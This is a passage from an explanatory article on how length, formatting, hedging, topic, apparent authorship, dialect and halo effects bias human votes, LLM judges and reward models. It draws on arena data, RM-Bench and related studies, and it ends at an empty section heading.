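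$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a chatbot's score, $z_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. It then standardised the differences so that the weights are comparable.

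Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If two chatbots have equal scores and one answer is longer by one standard deviation on this measure, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, barely change the odds. When LMSYS left length out of the model, those three rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, because long answers contain more formatting and the formatting coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

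The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

These coefficients do not measure a preference for length alone, because the model accounts for each chatbot's average strength but not the quality of each answer. If a chatbot's longer answers are also more complete, the length coefficient includes the effect of completeness, much as it did in the worked example. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and cites step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

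The coefficients also vary between arenas. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI models each trained a chatbot from the same starting point, and visitors compared the results in two rounds. Huang and colleagues fitted the same four features to 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round (95% interval) | Second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
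| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Bold type seems to matter in the first round but not in the second. With so few votes, the model cannot reliably separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Lists had a larger coefficient in both rounds than in 2024, but the columns are only roughly comparable because each arena standardises the features over its own votes.

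Length is hard to separate from content, as one chatbot in that study shows. Between the rounds, the median length of its answers grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even after the adjustment for length and formatting, its rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot to 35 below. The shorter answers had probably left out things people wanted.

### A larger study of French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a much larger analysis that also covers vocabulary and sentence structure. It studies 137,293 votes on French-language answers from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measures each answer as it stood when the visitor voted, and leaves out ties. The table shows how the odds of winning change for each standard deviation by which one answer exceeds the other on a given property.

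| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Lists seem to have a large effect when measured alone but have almost none in the full model, so the first estimate mostly reflects other features that tend to appear with lists. The effect of bold type shrinks less, but it is still small. Bold type raises the odds of winning by 11%, which turns a 50% chance into 52.6%.

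Vocabulary variety, which a writer would recognise as part of style, has the largest positive association in the full model. The researchers measured it by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words within a moving 50-token window, which makes the measure almost independent of an answer's length. They avoid calling it richness because technical terms can also raise it.

Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. A scorer that adds the same bonus for every extra word would therefore misrepresent the preferences of even those voters who like longer answers.

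All the figures in the table control for the general strength of the chatbot that wrote each answer. Without that control, the full model gives +29.1% for bold type instead of +11.0%, and +23.7% for average sentence length instead of +2.3%. Chatbots that write long sentences tend to win, but an answer gains little from having longer sentences than its chatbot usually writes. Reward model training includes no separate term for the chatbot behind each answer, so a reward model trained on these votes could learn the larger associations.

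The effect of bold type was also smaller in longer conversations. In the full model it was 15.8% when visitors voted after a single request and 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Perhaps people give less weight to formatting once they have read more. But visitors decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Tone can affect votes in the same way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the Chatbot Arena model. As LMArena notes, a positive tone may accompany better answers, so this analysis has the same weakness as the one for length.

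### RM-Bench: presentation against correctness

Arena votes can reveal which style preferences the labels may contain, but they don't measure how strongly a trained reward model responds to style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on cases where the better-presented response can be the incorrect one. It includes a correct and an incorrect response to each of about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For prompts that a chatbot should refuse, the correct response is a refusal.

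The responses started out detailed and formatted with headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and then summarise that to make a concise one. Three versions of the correct response and three of the incorrect one form nine pairs:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
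| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has a richer presentation than the incorrect one in easy pairs, the same presentation in normal pairs, and a plainer one in hard pairs. A scorer based only on correctness would do equally well on all three, while one based only on presentation would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

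The paper's example is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave the correct version a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Here are some results for the three kinds of pair, including two from 2026:

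| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (2024) | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's 2024 pairs (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HelpSteer3 (2026) | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |

The first Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, but on hard pairs it was slightly worse than guessing. As a rough estimate, if score gaps follow a normal distribution, its 74.7% accuracy on normal pairs means the correct response led by 0.67 standard deviations on average. Giving one response the richer presentation moved the gap by about 0.66 standard deviations, so presentation mattered about as much as correctness. For the Qwen3-8B model, presentation mattered about one and a half times as much as correctness.

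RM-Mistral-7B also did best of the scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench, where the preferred texts are longer on average. It strongly favours richer presentation on RM-Bench, so some of its lead may come from length.

Training on human labels does not stop a reward model from depending on presentation. The Qwen3-8B model comes from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which trained nine models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. These models scored 79% to 94% on easy pairs and 21% to 44% on hard ones. With one small base model, a new architecture raised the overall average from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy on hard pairs from 34.7% to 21.1%. Someone comparing only the averages would have chosen the model that depended more on presentation.

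The same Bradley-Terry loss can give much better results with different data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people verify a core set of pairs, using search engines to check facts and running any code. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples and concentrating on cases that resembled the reward model's mistakes. The training set had 26 million pairs. Two of the models, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 86.5% and 93.5% on hard pairs. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), one of the two averaged 92.8% over all RM-Bench pairs, slightly above the 91.5% for that paper's own judge, a much larger language model.

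The smallest model in the Skywork series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8% on hard pairs. We would expect this from the second route, since a weaker network detects errors less reliably and so gains more from relying on presentation. But a weaker network would also do worse for other reasons, so the low score doesn't prove that the second route is responsible.

RM-Bench doesn't isolate presentation perfectly. Its concise mathematical solutions average about 320 tokens and the formatted ones 720, so the concise ones may omit steps that a careful reader would want. In the general-knowledge pairs, the incorrect detailed responses average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a scorer that favours shorter responses has an advantage even in some "normal" pairs. The benchmark also tests whether a scorer prefers correct responses, rather than better-written ones. It shows how strongly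 presentation can compete with correctness in the score, but testing a style scorer would require a version that pairs plainly presented good prose with richly formatted bad prose.

### Newer models can penalise length

A scorer can also favor plain or short responses. In the original RM-Bench results, SOLAR, a chatbot whose word probabilities served as a score, got 69.4% on hard pairs and only 57.5% on easy ones, apparently because it favored plain responses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes how this can happen in models that combine scores for several attributes. If the combination subtracts points for verbosity, a longer correct response can lose to a short incorrect one, even when its other scores are higher.

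*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of error with school mathematics problems, whose solutions can vary in length without changing the answer. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often five reward models scored the short and long versions of the correct solution above the incorrect one.

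| Reward model | Correct solution, usual length | Correct solution, verbose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at the usual length, and its 83.7% on verbose solutions comes from choosing the longer text. The four newer models favored shorter text. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose responses, and seem to have overcorrected. The three Skywork models belong to the series that scored well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, so a high score there does not rule out a penalty for length.

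Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because a solution stretched to almost three times its length is usually worse writing, and the small model may have introduced mistakes while stretching it. But a scorer meant to put correct mathematics first should not score a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one is wordy.

A model can penalize padding even if its scores correlate positively with length, so a simple correlation would have missed the penalty. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. Those figures pool responses to many prompts, and longer responses may also be better ones. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

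### The cost of sounding unsure

The same study measured the effect of hedging on four sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing answers stated directly with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The researchers reasoned that a good reward model should prefer a hedged correct answer to any incorrect one, since the hedge changes the tone but not the answer.

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

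When both answers were wrong, the researchers wanted the models to prefer the hedged one because it was at least honest about the doubt. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model usually preferred the confident one.

The experiment doesn't show where this preference comes from. Judges may find hedged answers irritating or less useful. Or chatbots may hedge more often when they are wrong, so that hedging predicts a bad answer in the training data even if judges ignore it. One cautious phrase would probably matter less in a long essay. The test answers were a single sentence, so the hedge made up much of the text.

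Length and hedging seem to have fairly simple effects inside these models, since removing a single direction from the network's internal representation greatly reduced both effects in most cases. The scores also varied slightly with which language model's writing a text resembled, but that effect was harder to isolate.

### When length or formatting is part of the style

Whether length is a confound depends on the target attribute. A score for concision has to depend on length. Marking down the verbose mathematics solutions is an error if the score should measure correctness, but may be right if it should measure economical prose. Similarly, whether hedging is a fault depends on the subject. "I'm not entirely sure" weakens a sentence about simple arithmetic, but a historian writing about disputed evidence needs phrases like it.

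The effect of formatting depends on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests into tasks roughly, by keyword, and found that bold type was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice and 15.1% higher odds for writing tasks. For translation the estimate was negative, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Code blocks helped answers to programming requests and hurt answers to writing requests. Voters seem to reward formatting that suits the task, which is a judgement about style in the ordinary sense. A scorer that is given only the text, without the request, cannot fully make that judgement.

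The French study also tested whether formatting was just a distraction for voters. If it were, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to benchmarks of chatbot capability. The correlation with one broad index of capability was 0.717 for the original ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language too. On all seven benchmarks, the ranking adjusted for formatting had a slightly lower correlation than the original, although each difference was small enough to be chance. The adjustment therefore brought no visible gain in measuring capability, even though its full form moved many chatbots by ten places or more. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. These results don't settle how a style score should treat formatting, because the benchmarks measure capability rather than style.

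Researchers who build a style scorer need to decide whether formatting, such as headings, counts as style before they collect labels, and state their decision in the question they give judges. Otherwise, some judges may count headings as part of the style and others may ignore them. Researchers who care only about the sentences can tell judges to consider nothing else, though the judge in QuRating only partly followed instructions of this kind.

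A good style score can correlate with length even when length is not part of the target. In the worked example, true style and length have a correlation of 0.6, so a perfect style score would also have a correlation of 0.6 with length. A score that gives length no weight has a correlation of 0.71 with true style. Removing the part of the score that length can predict lowers its correlation with true style to 0.50, because this also removes the real tendency of longer texts in that collection to be better written.

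## How topic, authorship and general quality enter the score

A text's subject, apparent author and overall quality can affect a style score in the same two ways as length. Judges may respond to them, or the network may use them as clues to the style that judges preferred. Unlike length and formatting, these properties can't be counted, and they are also harder to hold constant. Padding a paragraph leaves its meaning mostly intact, but changing a page's subject from car parts to an art gallery requires replacing most of the words.

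### Subjects that score well on style

The most direct evidence on how topic affects scores comes from QuRating's style scorer, a Bradley-Terry model trained without prompts. Wettig and colleagues scored a million stretches of text and found that books scored high on style, as one would hope. They also sorted ordinary web pages into 25 groups by vocabulary, and the group whose most distinctive words were "book" and "author" tended to score high too. A page isn't well written just because it is about books, but people who write about books may write better than average. Almost every group contained a wide range of scores, so the scorer does more than recognise subjects.

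Some of the documents that the educational-value score ranked highly were about schools and universities but were not themselves educational. A style scorer could similarly give high scores to pages that are about poetry but are not written in a poetic style.

The team then used AboutMe, a collection of 10 million web pages with information on each page's topic and on the social role and region of the person or organisation behind it. They selected 10% of the pages, giving those with higher style scores a better chance. If style scores were unrelated to a category, about 10% of its pages would be selected.

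| | Among the most often kept | Among the least often kept |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Art and galleries (14%), writing and books (14%), design (13%) | Equipment (7%), cars (7%), online shops (7%) |
| Social role | Art therapist (17%), travel writer (16%), wedding planner (16%) | Hacker (8%), YouTuber (8%), system administrator (9%) |
| Region | Southern Europe (12%), Western Europe (12%) | Eastern Asia (8%), Southern Asia (8%) |

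The differences in score are larger than they look from these percentages, because the team sampled pages the same way it had sampled training data. With that method, one extra standard deviation of score makes a page only about 1.6 times as likely to survive. If the scores in both groups are equally spread out, gallery pages must score roughly 1.4 standard deviations higher on average than car pages to survive twice as often. By the same calculation, the regional difference, which Wettig and colleagues call mild, is about 0.8 standard deviations. The imbalances were much larger when they took only the top-scoring pages.

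This doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, because galleries may take more care over their prose than car dealers do, and many shopping pages are little more than lists. To test for bias, someone would have to ask readers to judge the style of gallery and car pages, then check whether gallery pages still score higher than car pages that readers consider equally well written.

Training on pairs about the same topic only partly prevents the reward model from favouring certain topics. Both texts in a pair get the same topic bonus, so it cancels out and the training loss doesn't penalise it. The same happens to a length bonus when the texts are equally long. Training on pairs that cross topics, chosen so that each topic wins about half the time, would penalise a topic bonus.

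### What authorship research found about topic

Researchers who identify authors by their style have struggled for decades to separate style from topic. Authors usually have favourite subjects, so a model can identify them by learning those subjects instead of their style. These models are not Bradley-Terry scorers and don't rank texts by quality, so the evidence is relevant by analogy.

Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, surveys many examples. The accuracy of one classifier, which used sequences of three characters, fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers swapped the domains used for training and testing. On a benchmark meant to test whether models can recognise authors across topics, a model that used only content words scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the benchmark's topics evidently overlapped a great deal. In a Greek newspaper collection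 with two authors, even the use of function words varied with topic, significantly so for four out of ten frequent ones. Wang concludes that no feature is independent of topic in itself, since the result also depends on how a model encodes the feature, how it compares texts and which texts it is tested on.

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, tried to measure the overlap. They collected abstracts by 203 artificial intelligence researchers, all written by 2022 so that none could have been written with a modern chatbot. Their classifier turns an abstract into a list of numbers and picks the author whose known abstracts have the closest numbers. They tested it on real abstracts and versions that a language model wrote from outlines.

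| Abstract | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The author's own | 53.2% |
| The same paper, in the language model's default style | 31.0% |
| Another author's paper, in an imitation of the author's style | 0.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% |

Without the author's style, the classifier was still right 31.0% of the time, about 60 times the rate of random guessing. Popp and colleagues warn against crediting content with 31 points of its accuracy and style with the other 22. When style and content both point to the same author, the classifier can often identify the author from either one, so the drop from removing style may understate how much it can learn from style alone. The 0.3% is ambiguous too. The classifier may ignore style when the subject is unfamiliar, or the language model may have failed to carry the author's style over to a new subject.

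Restricting the subject matter is one way to limit the problem. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to score how similar two passages are in style, using 978 books of fiction by 489 authors in four categories, such as adventure stories. Both passages in a pair came from the same category, and the test authors did not appear in training. For the best network, training widened the average gap in similarity between same-author and different-author pairs from 0.06 to 0.41.

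This controls only for broad subject. Two adventure novels by one author may both be set at sea, while another author's are set in the desert. Wang recommends stricter controls, including texts by different authors in the same conversation and parallel texts with the same content. For a style scorer, the closest equivalent would be several writers telling the same story.

### Text that resembles a particular model's writing

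A scorer may also respond to who or what wrote a text. One warning sign is that QuRating's style scores tend to be higher for text that a language model can predict easily. Wettig and colleagues measured predictability with Llama-2-7b and found that its rank correlation with style was 0.50, compared with −0.02 for required expertise. Some of the correlation with style is reasonable, because misspelt or garbled text is both hard to predict and badly written. But the scorer may also mark down original metaphors, which are hard to predict, and favour chatbot prose, which is very predictable.

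Fein, Lamparth and colleagues looked for something more specific, a preference for the writing of particular language models. They tested five general preference models and used ten other models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, as reference points. For a response and a reference model $m$, write $s_m$ for the average log-probability per byte that $m$ assigns to the response. The researchers then calculated

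$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s_k \text{ over the other nine models } k$$

Subtracting the median removes most of the general predictability. A high value means that the response is much more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. The researchers calculated this difference for 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user requests, and measured its rank correlation with the reward score.

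The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model. Squaring them suggests that resemblance to a typical reference model accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. For individual reference models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation. The older DeBERTa reward model was no more sensitive to this resemblance than the newer ones.

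These are correlations between existing texts, so they don't show that a family's phrasing in itself raises a reward model's score. Responses typical of one model may simply be better. The analysis also pools different requests, so prompt offsets could produce some of the correlation if certain kinds of request are unusually easy for a reference model.

A 1% effect hardly matters for sorting a varied pile of essays, but it could matter for comparing two chatbots by style score, because a small bonus for one chatbot's habits would apply to all of its responses and would not average out over a large sample.

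### Preferences inherited from the base model

Reward models keep some of their base model's leanings after training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, had favoured "Freedom".

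Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any instruction training.

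To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only until about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. Even with that much data, models built on Qwen still differed from both.

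Many writing scorers, including the one trained on LitBench, have fewer than half that many training pairs. But the threshold may differ for other questions, and an experiment with one-word answers cannot show that a Gemma-based style scorer would rate a tender family memoir above an equally well-written story about ambition. A developer could investigate by training the same style scorer from two base models and reading the texts on which the two scorers' ratings differ most. This would miss any preference the base models share.

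### General merit and the halo effect

A judge asked about a text's style may respond partly to its overall quality. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a general impression or one outstanding quality affects the judgement of everything else. For example, an essay with a brilliant argument can seem better written than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on the effect in human ratings going back to Edward Thorndike in 1920, and has its language-model judges consider one criterion at a time to reduce it.

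QuRating also put each criterion in a separate prompt. This stops one answer from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole text every time and may form the same general impression. Narrower definitions might help, since "polished and beautiful" could describe either single sentences or the whole text. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) compares several descriptions of each criterion, including one that ties fluency to individual sentences and coherence to how the sentences work together.

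The obvious way to look for a halo is to check whether scores for different attributes rise and fall together. Suppose style and factual accuracy are unrelated across a set of texts, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A judge reports

$$\text{style score} = \text{style} + a \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad \text{accuracy score} = \text{accuracy} + a \times \text{style}$$

The correlation between the two reported scores is then $2a/(1+a^2)$. With $a = 0.25$ it is 0.47, close to most of the correlations between criteria in QuRating. But a judge with no halo would also produce 0.47 if writing quality and accuracy really were that correlated in the texts.

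A halo of this size has little effect on average, since the reported style score still has a correlation of 0.97 with true style, but it can distort particular comparisons. If two texts are equally well written and one is two standard deviations more accurate, the more accurate one scores 0.5 higher on style, which is enough to decide many close comparisons.

Correlations in real data need similarly careful interpretation. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence. An incorrect answer is rarely helpful, so the first correlation would be high even without a halo effect. The second is weak evidence that annotators judged coherence separately, because coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4 and ratings that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with others. In the older HelpSteer collection, where coherence varied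 more, its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63.

Better evidence comes from comparing judges on the same texts. If one judge is more generous than the others about both an essay's style and its argument, the essay's merits can't explain this, because every judge read the same essay. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies a residual measure of this general kind to 12 language models that scored student essays. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but they mostly reflected students who were good at several things. The residual correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Some trained human raters showed about as much halo as the average model, and others showed less. The study found no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained people, and it leaves the question open.

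Human judges differ in how well they separate criteria. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, experts treated four criteria as distinct, while crowdworkers' ratings were more like a single judgement of quality. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two language models on these summaries. The pattern in the models' ratings was closer to the experts' than to the crowdworkers', but matched neither. The models' reported fluency scores agreed with the experts' ratings less than chance would predict, but the outputs of probes, simple predictors trained on a model's internal activity, agreed with the experts' fluency ratings.

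A reward model's final layer works much like a probe, so the reward model could learn to measure fluency better than the same network's written judgments do, provided that the labels come from people who judge fluency well. If the labels come from a language model's stated choices, the reward model will learn those choices, including any halo effect.

### Who the judge thinks wrote the text

Beliefs about the author can have a similar effect, and the evidence for this is experimental rather than correlational. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Evaluators then chose which of two passages better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

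Some evaluators saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among language models. This moved the Bradley-Terry score gap by about 0.56 for people and 1.44 for the models. A gap of 1.44 between two otherwise equal texts would give the higher-scoring one an 81% chance of winning. A second experiment, in which 14 language models judged texts written by all 14, found an effect of 25.8 percentage points.

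The labels affected judgements even when the text had to follow a rule that anyone can check. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Language models chose it 29% of the time when the label correctly named GPT-4, and 64% of the time when the label credited a human. People chose it less often when the label credited a human, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the GPT-4 label, though only about 30 people judged it under each label.

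The reasons in the models' explanations also changed. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. When both explanations mentioned how well the passages followed the formal rules, the judgement on that point switched to the other passage in 30% of cases. When both mentioned clarity, the judgement on clarity switched in only 9%.

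The evaluators were people and prompted language models, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about reward models, which rarely see an author's name. But it does show how labels for a style scorer could go wrong. Judges who know that a chatbot wrote one of the texts may mark it down, and the scorer will then learn to penalise whatever features distinguish chatbot prose. Hiding the source seems to help a good deal. Without authorship labels, the language models chose GPT-4's version about half the time, so any guesses they made about authorship had little overall effect.

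### Dialect

A reward model's preference for standard English can be mistaken for a preference for good style. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench pairs from mainstream American English into this dialect. Accuracy fell by an average of four points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

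All 17 models also scored the mainstream English versions higher than the African American Language translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They preferred mainstream responses even when the user wrote in African American Language, so a chatbot trained with these scores would learn not to reply in the user's dialect.

The translations may exaggerate the bias. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated one of the two translation tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model could give its awkward output a lower score for that reason alone. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. For RM-Mistral-7B, the gap in favour of mainstream English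 shrank from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.08. But tweets are unlike the responses these models were trained on, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, so the size of the bias in ordinary responses remains uncertain.

The wording of the question may matter more than these mixed results suggest. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweet pairs from the collection that supplied most of the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects*. They asked three language models to rate the tweets on 12 traits. Even when the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally gave the mainstream versions higher ratings for positive traits and lower ratings for negative ones. The largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are close to what a judge considers when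 asked which text is more polished.

The differences mostly grew when the models rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. The gaps between the ratings themselves also widened, so the rise wasn't only due to more consistent ratings. This is a drawback of collecting labels by comparison, since the format that helped GPT-3.5-turbo rank ten documents by style may also make a judge more likely to penalise a dialect.

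The models in this experiment gave ratings instead of choosing a winner, so the experiment shows a risk of bias in the labels but doesn't measure bias in a Bradley-Terry style score. Whether a score should respond to dialect also depends on the attribute it is meant to measure. A score for closeness to formal written English should respond to dialect, but a score for vivid or graceful writing should not fall merely because a sentence drops "is".

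### Gender and other stereotypes

Tests for social bias vary in how well they isolate that bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and related chatbots, and studied five leading reward models in detail. One test checked whether models preferred stereotypical continuations of a short context to ones that contradicted the stereotype. The leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but prefer those about gender and professions. Averaging the results across these categories could make the models look neutral.

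Across 24 reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more, with a rank correlation of 0.56. They tended to avoid gender stereotypes less, with a correlation of −0.37.

The two continuations in such a pair differ in content, and one may also be better phrased, so the result shows which statements a general preference model scores higher but little about how it scores style. Another of the tests, WinoGender, is much easier to adapt. Each comparison uses 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gendered expression, such as "he" or "she", so the style of both sentences is the same by almost any definition. If a style scorer consistently gave one version a higher score, the researcher would know this was an error without asking readers which sentence was better written.

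## Testing what the score responds to by rewriting texts

A correlation between score and length can't show whether the scorer rewards length or the longer texts are better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three settings for reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against marking schemes. Within a question, longer answers tended to get higher marks, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same, averaging 0.875 of full marks compared with 0.868. At the highest effort setting, Luna scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet, even though its answers averaged 234 characters and Sonnet's averaged 538.

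Lin explains this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses between them. Among answers to the same question, those that cover more of the marking scheme are longer and better. But the difference in length between the two models' answers comes mostly from writing habits, and the extra length earns no marks.

This is plausible, but the comparison between Luna and Sonnet is a correlation too. If Sonnet's answers were slightly less complete and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages could also be equal. The judges were language models with marking schemes, so the study provides little evidence about reward models. Testing whether length itself raises a score requires changing a text's length and leaving the rest alone.

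### The basic test

A rewriting test has four steps:

1. Define the attribute as something a text either has or lacks, such as a formal tone, and label each text in a collection.
2. Have a language model rewrite each text to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Score both versions of each text with the same prompt.
4. For each text, subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, then average the differences.

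The average score difference between the two versions estimates how much the attribute moves the score. For example, an effect of 0.4 would give the version with the attribute a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompt offset cancels because both versions answer the same prompt, which wouldn't happen if we compared formal and informal texts that answer different prompts.

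The rewriting instruction largely determines what the test measures. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with additional information test different attributes. A researcher studying style would likewise get different rewrites by asking for "more polished" and "more vivid" text, and needs to read a sample of them. Some attributes also don't make sense for some texts. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment and then change it back, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

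### Why one rewrite is not enough

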